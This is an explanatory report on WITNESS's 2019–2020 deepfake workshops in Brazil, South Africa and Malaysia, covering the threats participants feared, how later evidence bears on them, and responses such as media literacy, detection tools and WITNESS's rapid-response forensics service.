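# Sam Gregory's deepfake consultations in Brazil, Africa and Southeast Asia, 2019–2020

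## What were the workshops, and how were they run?

In 2019 and early 2020, the human rights organisation WITNESS held three one-day workshops on deepfakes in São Paulo, Pretoria and Petaling Jaya, a city next to Kuala Lumpur. About ninety people attended, mostly activists, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and technologists. They learned how the technology worked, voted on the harms they most expected from it, and discussed what platforms, newsrooms and lawmakers should do. Companies and legislators in the United States and Europe were already designing responses, and WITNESS wanted people elsewhere to have a say in them.

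WITNESS helps people use video to defend human rights. It began in the United States after a bystander filmed police beating a Black man, and it has since helped activists gather footage of war crimes, police violence and land disputes. It also lobbies the platforms that host such footage, and contributed to YouTube's tool for blurring faces. Deepfakes matter to WITNESS because footage of a real killing is less convincing as evidence if any recording might be a forgery.

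Sam Gregory, who had joined WITNESS in 2000, led the workshops as its program director. WITNESS announced his promotion to executive director on 4 April 2023, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (2023). He stepped down on 28 August 2026, after what WITNESS counted as three and a half years in the post. In between, he testified to both houses of the US Congress on AI and synthetic media, according to Aspen Digital's *Sam Gregory*.

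The workshops belonged to a project that Gregory started in 2018 under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". The first of the twelve recommendations in WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* is to tone down the rhetoric, on the grounds that deepfakes extend existing problems and that alarm itself does harm. Gregory made the same argument in an interview, *A scientist's opinion* (2019), saying that talk of the "end of truth" helps people who already want the public to believe nothing.

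A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Synthetic media is the wider class of AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio, images and text, harmful or not. WITNESS (2018) used "deepfake" for face swaps only, but by the time of the workshops the word also covered cloned voices and lip movements matched to a new soundtrack. A shallowfake is misleading media made without AI, such as a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down to make her seem drunk, or a burning building in India presented as a scene from South Africa.

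Shallowfakes were widespread in 2019, but political deepfakes were rare. Presenters in Pretoria said that deepfakes were not yet a problem in politics. They cited an estimate by Deeptrace, a Netherlands-based group that tracked deepfakes, that about 96 per cent of deepfake videos online targeted women, usually with sexual content. By March 2020 the presenters in Petaling Jaya had one prominent political case to show, a pair of videos in which the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari appeared to speak English and a local dialect. Participants were therefore judging an existing harm when they voted on sexual deepfakes, but had to predict most of the other threats.

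### From a US expert meeting to three regional workshops

The project's first meeting took place in the United States on 11 June 2018. WITNESS and First Draft, a project on misinformation then based at Harvard, brought together thirty technologists, machine learning specialists, human rights researchers and journalists. They worked through and added to a list of threat scenarios that the organisers had drafted. WITNESS's report on the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), admits that voices from the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) were under-represented and recommends including them.

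In February 2019 WITNESS and George Washington University brought together researchers who build detection tools and people who verify footage for a living. Gregory and French wrote up the meeting in *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?* In May WITNESS met community activists and media makers in Rio de Janeiro, and in June it co-hosted a meeting for large technology and media companies with the BBC and the Partnership on AI, a coalition on AI policy. In *Emerging Threats and Opportunities* (2019), a planning document from that summer, WITNESS presents Brazil as the first place outside the US for this kind of threat modelling, which means describing who might use a technology against whom, how, and with what harm.

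The agenda for the São Paulo workshop of 25 July 2019 took the conclusions of the Rio meeting as its starting premises. Lana Souza, a journalist from the Complexo do Alemão favelas who had attended the Rio meeting, spoke about it at the workshop. Over 25 people came, nearly all of them from Brazilian institutions, including the fact-checking agencies Lupa and Aos Fatos, the newspaper Folha, the digital rights group Coding Rights and the city's education department, though Facebook staff also attended.

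A workshop in Pretoria followed on 26 November 2019, co-hosted by the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights. The centre's *WITNESS and Centre for Human Rights host Africa’s first deepfakes workshop* called it the first of its kind on the continent. Thirty people attended, from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe, with a few from Britain and Italy. They worked in fact-checking, digital rights, journalism, technology, movement leadership and the prevention of gender-based violence.

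The Petaling Jaya workshop, on 3 March 2020, was the largest and most diverse. Its 35 participants came from Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand, as well as India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan. Film-makers and specialists in international justice joined the usual professions. Facebook was represented, but Google and Twitter staff withdrew at the last minute because of Covid-19 travel bans.

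The series continued after that. Jackson and Castellanos (2023), in *Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Generative AI and Synthetic Media*, list a United States workshop in 2020, and Burle (2024), in *Fortalecendo a verdade na era das mídias sintéticas no Brasil*, dates the series from 2019 to 2021 and includes Europe. Both were reporting on later WITNESS workshops, in Nairobi and São Paulo, that continued the same discussion.

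Each of the three main workshops produced a long report. Bruno Paschoal wrote the São Paulo report, WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019), with Gregory's help, and arranged it as questions and answers rather than in the order of the day's events. Johnson compiled the Pretoria proceedings in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (2020) for the Centre for Human Rights, with editorial support from Corin Faife. The Malaysian report, WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020), names no author and mentions only a rapporteur.

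All three meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. This presumably made it easier for activists to talk about their own police and governments, but it also means readers often cannot tell whether a concern came from a community organiser or a platform employee. Paschoal's report helps most with this, because he marked each locally raised threat with the working group that raised it.

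### One day in Petaling Jaya

Gregory facilitated the Malaysian workshop. He asked participants to place themselves along a line according to whether they understood what deepfakes were, how worried they were now, and how worried they expected to be in ten years. Some worried participants spoke of marginalised communities such as the Rohingya. One person at the other end of the line thought deepfakes were no worse than the manipulated media already in circulation. Most expected to worry more over time.

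Presenters next briefed participants on the main deepfake technique at the time, in which two neural networks compete. One produces forgeries and the other tries to detect them, and the first improves with each failure until the second can no longer detect them. The presenters played a street scene from which the New York Times had digitally removed a policeman, and nobody could see where he had been. They also pointed out that the number of images of a face needed was falling quickly, from about 500 to as few as 16 in recent research.

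Two talks gave examples from the region. Damar Juniarto of SAFEnet, a Southeast Asian digital rights network, described disinformation in Indonesia and how governments used alarm about hoaxes to justify censorship and surveillance. Dia Kayyali of WITNESS spoke about gender-based violence and discussed the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose face someone had inserted into a pornographic video that then spread on WhatsApp.

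The participants voted on threats only after all this. They then split into groups for fact-checking and disinformation, for media, and for human rights and social movements. Each group had a WITNESS facilitator and discussed which threats mattered most in its members' own work and which were missing from the wall.

The afternoon sessions covered responses to deepfakes. Francesco Marra, who researches image forensics at the University of Naples Federico II, joined by Skype because of Italy's new travel restrictions. He played four silent clips of Barack Obama and asked which were real. Nobody guessed that all four were fake. Participants then split into new groups to discuss media literacy, journalism and detection, and platforms. Afterward, everyone answered questions about provenance tools, which record a piece of media's origin and edits, and commented on the rules Facebook, Twitter and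 YouTube had written for manipulated video.

The Pretoria workshop followed much the same order. Marra spoke there as well, and Thandi Smith of Media Monitoring Africa covered South African disinformation. In the last exercise, participants commented on a draft Twitter policy, and WITNESS passed their comments to the company. The São Paulo workshop had a looser structure, with seven speakers and both threats and solutions left to the afternoon. Two of the speakers used deepfakes for art or satire. One of them, the humorist Bruno Sartori, played his deepfakes of President Jair Bolsonaro and said he now needed about four days and 4,000 images to prepare a face, down from around thirty days a year earlier. A public debate followed that evening in a city library.

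### The voting rules

At each site, WITNESS used dot voting, in which people put stickers on the listed items that matter most to them. The items were threat scenarios from earlier meetings, pasted on a wall. The other rules differed between sites, which matters when adding up the results.

In São Paulo, participants placed dots on a fixed list of threats, which were grouped under headings such as attacks on journalists and activists. Paschoal reports the eight threats they found most relevant, but not how many dots each person had.

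At the Pretoria workshop, each participant got green, red and yellow dots to mark which threats were easiest to tackle, which were most important, and which most needed collaboration. Johnson does not record which colour stood for which. A threat with many dots might therefore be important, easy to tackle, or too big for any one organisation, so Johnson reports the results as combinations, with some threats rated as priorities that called for the most collaboration and others as important but straightforward.

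In Petaling Jaya, each of the 35 participants had twelve red dots to place on threats, with no limit on how many could go on one. One person could therefore give a threat as much weight as twelve others who each gave it one dot. The organisers grouped the scenarios into ten broad categories, and WITNESS counted the dots both by scenario and by category. Gender-based attacks were the top scenario, but the top category was the drift towards "zero trust", WITNESS's heading for a public that no longer believes any recording or institution. A category's total also depended on how many scenarios the organisers had put in it.

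Vote totals from different cities cannot be compared, because the number of voters and the questions differed, and so, as far as one can tell from the reports, did the number of dots per person. The threats that ranked highest in each city can be compared, with some caution.

### What the method can support

WITNESS invited a small group of people to each workshop. Its *Workshop report from 1st regional meeting + Key threats and preferred solutions* describes the participants as experts in relevant fields, together with people and communities who had already faced and countered disinformation or gender-based violence. This was a sensible way to find informed people, but their views are a poor measure of public opinion. Regional coverage also had gaps, since all six African countries represented in Pretoria have English as an official language, and the list for Petaling Jaya includes neither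 the Philippines nor Vietnam. The participants' professions also matter, because a group with many fact-checkers will tend to raise concerns about fact-checking.

The organiser also briefed participants before they voted, and the briefings were not neutral. When some participants in Petaling Jaya doubted that deepfakes were an urgent problem, Gregory argued that they should be seriously concerned now. In Pretoria, one woman said that the session on gender-based violence had broadened her understanding of what the technology does to women, and gender-based attacks then ranked high in the vote. The session may have raised their ranking, or people may have chosen them because they were the one harm that was already well documented. Holding an additional vote before the briefings would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Some briefing was unavoidable, though, because most of the non-experts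 in São Paulo hardly knew the technology, and their votes would have been of little use without it.

The list on the wall is the more serious problem. Johnson reports three threats as Pretoria's collaborative priorities: attacks on the credibility of public figures, human rights defenders and journalists; gender-based attacks on defenders and journalists; and "poisoning the well" of a leak with a few faked videos. All three appear in almost the same words in the list from June 2018, which was drawn up at a meeting where Global South voices were under-represented. WITNESS later noted "significant consistency" in the threats that its Global South workshops identified. Some of that consistency must come from showing participants much the same list, though they were free to choose different threats from it.

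The method works well for other purposes. In 2019 there were too few political deepfakes for platforms or newsrooms to use a survey of incidents to decide what to prepare for. People who had already experienced doctored photographs, false captions and police violence could at least describe how a better forgery would fit into attacks they knew. A day of discussion with them produces scenarios with a likely attacker and victim, and a rough sense of which scenarios informed people take seriously, but it cannot establish how probable each one is.

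In the group work, participants could also add threats that were not on the list. Grassroots activists in São Paulo described police jailing local leaders on the basis of a faked video. The disinformation group in Pretoria raised falsehoods about climate change in places where people already fight over resources. In Petaling Jaya, participants from southern Thailand feared forged confessions, and the fact-checkers imagined a "source" who uses someone else's face in a live video chat and then turns to blackmail. At all three sites, however, this discussion came after participants had voted with dots. A threat they added could win votes only if WITNESS carried it over to the next workshop, where a different group would vote.

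## Which threats did participants fear most, and have they come about?

Participants in all three cities feared sexual deepfakes and fakes that would discredit activists and journalists. Many expected these attacks to come from their own police, army or government. Since then, sexual deepfakes have spread widely, and people in several countries have dismissed apparently genuine videos as deepfakes. Deceptive deepfakes of politicians were rarer than expected in the 2024 elections in India and Taiwan. The gravest fear was that a fake would get an activist jailed or killed, and this is the hardest to check.

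### São Paulo: reputation and safety

Participants in São Paulo chose eight threats from a list on the wall, and WITNESS published the eight without ranking them. Three were attacks on people: false material meant to ruin the reputations of journalists and activists, sexual images of public figures or bullying victims, and false allegations against social movements and marginalised groups. Participants also expected video to lose its value as evidence, and a flood of contradictory fakes, or "firehose of falsehood", to overwhelm fact-checkers. The other three were conspiracy campaigns, growing distrust of institutions, and AI-generated messages tailored to a person's psychological profile.

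Lana Souza, the journalist from Complexo do Alemão, said favela residents worried about getting home alive and about their reputations, and cared little about how deepfakes worked. A fake video could get an activist killed by drug dealers or the police, and exposing the fake a day later would not help. Activists also need local trust, because without it they lose access to the people whose rights they defend.

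Simpler fakes had already done some of this damage. Souza described how Raull, an activist in Rio, fought to get Facebook to verify his profile because impostors were spreading false stories under his name. The working groups expected deepfakes to extend such attacks. The grassroots group feared faked evidence against local leaders. The human rights and technology groups feared that someone would alter old footage to implicate protesters in a recent event, and thought that most people knew about doctored photographs but did not yet suspect video.

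Joana Varon, founder of Coding Rights, recalled a video from the previous election campaign that seemed to show the future governor of São Paulo state in an orgy. She considered it closer to a shallowfake than a deepfake. He won anyway, and she asked how much damage such a video would have done to a woman.

### Pretoria: violence by the state and by mobs

Participants in Pretoria also prioritised gender-based attacks and attacks on credibility, but much of their discussion was about physical violence. Organisers of social movements feared that police or soldiers would use doctored footage to justify killings, for instance by making a person they had shot look armed. In a blog post about the workshop, WITNESS (2019) compared this with the Marikana massacre of 2012, when South African police shot striking miners. According to the post, investigators later found that police had planted the weapons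 seen near the bodies in photographs of the scene.

The post wrongly says that 46 miners were shot dead. The massacre on 16 August killed 34 people, and ten more died in related incidents over three days earlier that week, according to Politicsweb's *Marikana a summary and analysis of the Farlam report*. Zuma, in *Release by President Jacob Zuma of the Report of the Judicial Commission*, also put the total at about 44. The comparison still holds. The inquiry found evidence that police had falsified and withheld documents, according to The Independent's *Police in South Africa 'lied about killing 34 miners' during pay strikes*. If police did plant the weapons, they had to alter the scene before anyone photographed it, whereas a deepfake would let them alter the picture instead.

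Participants also feared that a fake could set off mob violence. False videos claiming killings and deportations had circulated in South Africa that year during attacks on Nigerian businesses. The organisers gave an example from India, where someone cut the educational message from the end of a staged film about child abduction. Viewers took it for a real kidnapping, and mobs lynched innocent people. None of these videos required AI to make. The disinformation group in Pretoria expected false stories about LGBTI activists to serve as a pretext for violence and surveillance.

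Johnson lists "revenge porn", extortion, overwhelmed newsrooms and faked material in anti-vaccine campaigns among the threats that participants rated as important but straightforward to address. Participants underestimated how hard it would be to address at least one of these, the sexual images.

### Petaling Jaya: "zero trust" and the region's conflicts

After "zero trust", participants in Petaling Jaya ranked misinformation around elections, attacks on news processes, and the targeting or misuse of deepfakes by public figures highest among the threat categories, according to WITNESS. Among individual scenarios, they ranked gender-based attacks above cyberbullying, sexual deepfakes and attacks on the credibility of social movements. They also worried that courts short of resources would simply reject video evidence.

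In his talk, Damar Juniarto gave an example of how gender-based attacks already worked without AI. In 2019 someone shared an Indonesian activist's phone number and fake compromising pictures of her on dating apps and in WhatsApp groups. She received between 300 and 5,000 requests for "services" a day.

Many of the regional fears concerned governments and armed conflict. Participants said that many people in Myanmar believed whatever Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, told them, even when credible evidence contradicted her. They worried about deepfakes of her or of Buddhist monks during the 2020 elections. They accused the Indonesian state of spreading false news in West Papua while prosecuting journalists and activists there, and suspected the Thai military of running anonymous disinformation accounts in southern Thailand. In Sri Lanka, they said, most false news attacks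 targeted Muslims. The human rights group added that a government could shut down the internet and keep publishing its own version of events while civil society could not reply.

### How these fears differed from the American discussion

Gregory told the Malaysian group that participants in every region had identified five dangers. Deepfakes would put the most threatened activists and community leaders at greater risk, including from governments. They would weaken video as evidence, give journalists more to check than they could manage, and damage public trust by making it easy to call anything a deepfake. They would add to the rapid spread of rumours, hate speech and communal violence.

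Participants in Pretoria expected their own governments to use deepfakes against critics at home, and they feared that fakes would cause violence as well as spread false beliefs. Discussion in the United States had centred on a foreign power, typically Russia, using a fake of a senior politician to mislead or divide the public. WITNESS wrote that this scenario was "almost entirely absent" in Pretoria.

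WITNESS traced much of the difference to how far people trust their government, and especially to whether they can criticise it without reprisals. Activists who had faced the police at protests assumed that the police would use deepfakes against them. WITNESS had first noticed this in Brazil.

The explanation is plausible, but WITNESS did not measure trust, and it compared activists in Pretoria with American public debate. Americans who campaign against police violence might have given similar answers to the South Africans. WITNESS also suggested that the answers differed because people in smaller and less powerful countries have less reason to expect attacks from foreign states. Later research gives this some support. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India about the use of AI in political communication for *Generative Propaganda*, and found foreign states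 among the main propagandists only in Taiwan. People's fears probably depend as much on their country's rivals as on their own government.

### The liar's dividend

The possibility of deepfakes can do harm even when nobody has made one, because someone caught on video committing a crime can claim that the video is a deepfake. The law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend".

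Filming police violence is one of the main ways favela groups in Brazil defend themselves against it. Gregory explained in *A scientist's opinion* that these groups feared deepfakes, or even talk of them, would give people grounds to challenge any video they shot of police or soldiers. An accused officer would only have to raise a doubt, and the residents would then have to prove that their recording was real. The media group in Petaling Jaya had the same worry about the burden of proof. Another participant there said that governments in the Middle East were already exploiting suspicion of deepfakes to cover up scandals.

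By then at least two governments had faced disputes of this kind, both described in *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked strange in it, and critics called it a deepfake meant to hide his illness or death. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in the video.

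The other dispute was in Malaysia, where gay sex is illegal, less than a year before the Petaling Jaya workshop. A sex video allegedly showed a government minister, Azmin Ali, with a rival minister's male aide. The aide said the video was real, while Ali and the prime minister called it a deepfake. International experts found no sign of manipulation, though that does not establish who was in it. If the video was genuine, calling it a deepfake was an example of the liar's dividend. In Gabon, the doubt worked against the government, and the people who raised it may well have believed it.

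In *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'*, an essay for WIRED, Gregory (2021) described a video from the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021. A young woman leading an exercise class on a roundabout in the capital had accidentally filmed a military convoy behind her as it approached a checkpoint on its way to make arrests at parliament. Amateur investigators online debated for days whether she had used a green screen, but the video was real.

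Gregory used these amateurs' mistake to show how readily people now doubted genuine footage, though it was not strictly a liar's dividend, because the amateurs had no crime to hide. He warned that authoritarian governments could exploit this doubt. He wrote that Myanmar's army had repeatedly shared fake images and disputed real evidence of its abuses.

In another video from Myanmar, Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, said that he had given Aung San Suu Kyi dollars and gold bars. Some viewers cited visual noise as evidence that it was a deepfake. According to Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, Gregory thought a forced confession was more likely and attributed the noise to video compression. Participants from southern Thailand had feared forged confessions, but these viewers took what was probably real footage for a forgery, and so risked overlooking the coercion behind the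 confession.

These cases show that people do dismiss real video as fake, as participants feared. They do not show how often this happens, or whether it has helped any Brazilian police officer escape punishment. The claim about a "zero trust" society is much broader. To test it, researchers would need repeated surveys of how much people trust recordings and institutions, and a way to separate the effect of deepfakes from everything else that lowers trust.

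### Sexual deepfakes and the 96 per cent figure

Sexual deepfakes were the best-documented threat at the time of the workshops, largely because of Deeptrace's count. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites another 802, together 96 per cent of the total.

The workshop reports word this result differently. WITNESS's Malaysian report describes the 96 per cent as pornography targeted at women, which is close to the original. Johnson writes in one passage that 96 per cent of deepfakes target women, and in another that 96 per cent harass, bully and violate them. Strictly, the figure is the share of videos that were pornographic. Ajder and colleagues looked at gender separately, in samples from five deepfake pornography sites and 14 YouTube channels. All the subjects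 in the pornography sample were female, compared with 39 per cent in the YouTube sample.

The count was also a poor guide to the particular attacks that participants feared. They worried about activists and journalists, but 99 per cent of the women in the pornographic videos were entertainers. This may be partly because Deeptrace looked up names from the videos in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people, so it could easily have missed private individuals. The team also largely skipped the dark web and searched little beyond the English-speaking internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The count did not cover private messages either, such as those that spread the Rana Ayyub video.

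Later evidence leaves little doubt that the fear of sexual deepfakes has come true, including for many women outside public life. Daepp and colleagues describe such deepfakes as widespread in Taiwan, India and the rest of the world, and growing in quality and number. Their Indian interviewees said criminals were also using them for extortion. At a later workshop in Brazil, sexual and gender-based violence was the theme that resonated most, according to WITNESS's *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media* (2024). Participants there described fake sexual images of private citizens as well as attacks on female candidates and journalists.

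### Fewer political deepfakes than expected

Election misinformation was the second-highest category of threat in Petaling Jaya. Daepp and colleagues' study of the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India, which both had participants at the workshop, partly tests that fear. They interviewed 72 people. In both places they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and others who try to counter propaganda, and in India they also spoke to influencers, advertisers and political consultants who made online content.

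The people countering propaganda had expected AI to be used mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw relatively few. To describe what these people saw instead, Daepp and colleagues divided AI portrayals of politicians by whether the maker hid the use of AI and whether the portrayal helped or hurt the politician. They used "deepfake" only for portrayals that hurt the politician and whose makers hid the use of AI.

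| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes the politician** | "Soft fake": the Indian prime minister's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| **Attacks the politician** | "Deep roast": opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

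Indian creators had good reasons to avoid the last kind. They feared defamation charges, and well-known creators could lose work if anyone exposed a deception. They also had little need to deceive. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it came from AI, and the message still got across.

These incentives also help explain why sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements did spread. Scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk, and the makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or nobody enforces it. Neither group has a public reputation to protect. The fact-checking group in Petaling Jaya had named financial scams as a possible use of deepfakes.

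Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" led people to prepare for too narrow a threat. They were more concerned about propaganda that AI made cheaper, harder to detect and easier to translate. In what they call "AIPasta", a propagandist uses AI to reword one message many times, so that the posts look like the views of many people. In "precision propaganda", the propagandist adapts a message to a narrow audience, such as members of one caste or occupation.

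This criticism applies only partly to the workshops. The eight threats listed in São Paulo included tailored AI messages and floods of falsehood, and the media group in Petaling Jaya worried about faked public opinion. Some of the political examples that participants saw also fit the later pattern. Bruno Sartori's Bolsonaro videos were deep roasts, and Manoj Tiwari's videos in two languages resembled auth fakes. But the threat lists contained little about flattering or openly artificial propaganda.

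The fear of deceptive political deepfakes was therefore exaggerated for these two elections, but the evidence has limits. Interviews can only show what informed people noticed, so they can't measure how many fakes circulated. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan and finished their fieldwork in June 2024, and AI video has since become better and cheaper. Their findings can't establish what happened in Brazil's October 2026 election or in any African election. For Brazil in 2024, the only evidence is the view of several participants in the later WITNESS workshop, who said that shallowfakes were still the most common form of disinformation.

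### State use and violence

The threats that most distinguished these workshops from the American debate are also the hardest to judge. Gregory told the magazine Dazed that the most important ways authorities might use deepfakes were inside their own countries. His judgement was based on years of conversations with activists and journalists, but it does not document a case in which police used a deepfake to jail someone or excuse a killing.

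Such cases would be hard to find even if they had occurred. A conviction based on a forged video would look like any other, and the police who could investigate the forgery might have made it themselves. The whole country knew about the deaths at Marikana, yet it took a commission of inquiry to reveal that police had falsified documents about them. A favela leader whom police jailed on false evidence would probably not get such an inquiry.

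Mob violence is easier to observe, but AI's role in it is hard to isolate. False captions and simple edits had already helped to provoke attacks in India and South Africa before the workshops, so if a riot later followed a deepfake, a cruder fake might have provoked it just as easily. In 2024, Daepp and colleagues' interviewees in India feared that AI-generated content would deepen religious and caste divisions and lead to violence. They were describing a future danger, much as participants in Pretoria had five years earlier.

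## What responses did participants ask for, and what became of them?

Participants mostly wanted help with the fakes they already faced. They asked for public education in local languages, cheap tools for tracing old footage and spotting forgeries, platforms that would label more content than they removed, and provenance tools that would not expose the person filming. By 2026 they had some of this. WITNESS runs a service that connects journalists with forensic experts, and platforms label some manipulated video. But detection tools still fail on much of what people share, and platforms apply labels and provenance data unevenly.

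### Media literacy

When participants in Pretoria chose which responses to discuss, more than half joined the group on media literacy. It was the most popular group in Petaling Jaya too. WITNESS (2019) had expected an even split in Pretoria, and explained that activists could hardly teach AI forgery to people who were still fooled by much simpler disinformation.

Johnson records that the Pretoria group ranked its suggestions with stars. Translating the terminology into local languages got five, working through community leaders and gatekeepers four, and involving social media platforms three. Short videos and games, traditional media, and school lessons got two each, and teaching a critical mindset got one. There were only nineteen stars in total, so the exact order means little, but the top two suggestions fit what participants said elsewhere in the discussion. Many of them thought people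 trusted radio and local newspapers more than national outlets, and they worried that without African examples deepfakes would look like a Western problem.

Presenters in both cities warned against using such a campaign to teach people a list of visual flaws, and they told the same story to explain why. A researcher publicised his finding that faces in deepfakes did not blink. Within weeks someone sent him a deepfake that did, made with training data that included blinking. People who had learned the tip were now worse off than before, because they might take blinking as a sign that a video was real. The presenters preferred a checklist called SHEEP, for source, history, evidence, emotion and pictures, which also works on a real video with a false caption.

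Some trainers in Petaling Jaya wanted to make the training even simpler. A Cambodian participant who taught rural communities used a picture of one person's head on another's shoulders, which needed no explanation. Another trainer, who had done similar work with high school students, found that too much focus on technical terms was counterproductive, and participants in the discussion questioned whether to use the word "deepfake" at all.

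Participants also feared that warnings would make people cynical about genuine reports. The Pretoria group discussed how to avoid this and ended up debating who should regulate the media, without settling either question.

The advice about visual flaws still holds. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes an AI-generated news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador, with complicated camera movements, consistent lighting and believable gestures. There is less evidence that anyone delivered the education participants wanted. Wojciak and anlen, who both work for WITNESS, still name limited media literacy as one reason false claims about AI are hard to counter. When they examined a plainly manipulated video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, fact-checkers asked for a detailed analysis anyway, so they could teach readers how such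 fakes work.

### Why detectors fail

Francesco Marra, the forensics researcher who spoke in Pretoria and Petaling Jaya, explained that detection tools use several kinds of evidence. Some look for physical or visual mistakes, such as shadows that fall the wrong way or eyes of different colours, but these mistakes disappear as the generating software improves. Investigators can also compare a scene with outside facts, such as the weather that day, if they have any. Marra considered the most robust evidence to be the digital traces that cameras and editing programs leave in a file, which change when the image is altered.

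Social networks destroy much of that fingerprint when they compress uploaded videos, because compression discards the fine detail that contains it. Detectors may also miss fakes made with new methods, because they are trained on known deepfakes and learn to recognise the traces left by the software that made them. They work better on celebrities, because there is far more footage of them online to train on than there is of the community organisers whom participants worried about.

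Marra concluded that no detector was universal and that it was best to combine several. Participants wanted something simpler. In São Paulo they asked for tools that were cheap, accessible, and explainable to citizens and journalists. Participants in Petaling Jaya, none of whom said they understood media forensics, suggested something like a simple blood test for a suspect video. They also wanted a list of experts whom journalists could call. Gregory told them that no such helpline existed, and that researchers often published detector code without turning it into something a newsroom could use.

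### Tracing old videos on WhatsApp

Even a good deepfake detector would not have helped the journalists in São Paulo with most of their work, because they mainly dealt with shallowfakes, such as old videos shared with false captions. A detector might correctly find that nobody had altered the footage, but fact-checkers needed to find the original, and they had no way to run a reverse search on a video from WhatsApp. According to WITNESS, they said deepfake detection was "a luxury" until they could do that. Participants in Pretoria also asked for image search inside WhatsApp, since fact-checkers cannot see what people share in private groups.

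WhatsApp has partly met this request. By March 2020 it was developing a web search for frequently forwarded images, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a Search image on the web feature* (2020). 9to5Google later reported a magnifying-glass button for checking frequently forwarded messages in seven countries, including Brazil but not South Africa or Malaysia. In November 2024 WhatsApp began testing a broader version, described in Android Authority's *Is this image real?* (2024). Neowin's *WhatsApp beta starts testing reverse image search* explains that the user opens any image in a chat and chooses "Search on web", and the app sends the image to Google. Both articles describe a test version, so they do not show that every user received it. The feature searches for still images, whereas the São Paulo journalists wanted to trace videos.

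### Who should have the detectors?

Sharing detection tools widely lets forgers keep adjusting a fake until the detector passes it. In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI put this dilemma to focus groups of 12 to 15 people who had attended the Brazilian and African workshops. Many leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary organisation, but they also wanted open tools for community groups. They warned that an outsider might choose a country's biggest media company as the intermediary without noticing its ties to the government.

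The confession video from Myanmar showed the danger of open detection tools. People who doubted Phyo Min Thein's statement ran the video through an online detector, which gave a score of over 90 per cent for a deepfake. Tech Monitor's *How to win the war on deepfakes* reports that Deepware's software gave a score of 98 per cent, while software from a rival, Sensity, found no deepfake. Forensic experts whom WITNESS consulted could not be sure either way. Gregory judged that it "probably wasn't a deepfake", so the positive results were probably wrong, though nobody in these accounts proved it.

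The users could not have known that a detector's score of 98 per cent does not mean a video has a 98 per cent chance of being fake. The score depends on the forgeries the detector was trained on, and a badly compressed video may be unlike its training data. Writing about the case for WITNESS, Gregory concluded that open tools without support were "more dangerous than useful". He called for a standing group of experts to examine disputed videos quickly.

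WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send it suspicious recordings, and forensic specialists analyse them. It is close to the helpline that participants in Petaling Jaya asked for.

The Force's published cases include some clear successes. In Mexico, public detectors gave contradictory results for two versions of a picture that seemed to show President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo. According to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), the Force's specialists resolved the question with high confidence. In a Bolivian case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist identified speech rhythms and grammar that helped confirm that a recording of former president Evo Morales was genuine.

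In other cases even the specialists' tools struggled:

- **Cambodia:** Some tools could not analyse a leaked recording in which a former prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination, because they did not support Khmer.
- **Sudan:** The detectors had never learned from walkie-talkie audio, so analysts had little confidence in results for a transmission in which military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians.
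- **Ghana:** Results for a suspected deepfake of a politician were uncertain, partly because of compression and partly because of his darker skin.
- **Iran:** A clip of an Israeli strike in Tehran was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage. Refilming it had removed the metadata and hidden traces that detectors need. Many detectors also look for faces, and are little use on an explosion.

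A case from Georgia came closer to the participants' fear of false evidence against activists. A video was used in legal proceedings against protesters, and a detector flagged it as AI. The experts found that the detector had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle that someone had added to mark a detail. Without the experts, a court might have mistaken ordinary editing for forgery.

WITNESS staff chose these cases to illustrate lessons, so we can't use them to estimate how often the Force gets an answer. But many of the failures are the ones Marra described in 2019 and 2020. In Petaling Jaya, Gregory had said that nobody sold a deepfake detector. Now anyone can find one online, but journalists often still need to reach a specialist to get a result they can rely on. In 2025 WITNESS introduced the TRIED Benchmark for evaluating detectors on criteria such as performance on compressed files,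 language coverage and whether they explain their failures.

### Labels, removal and the Twitter consultation

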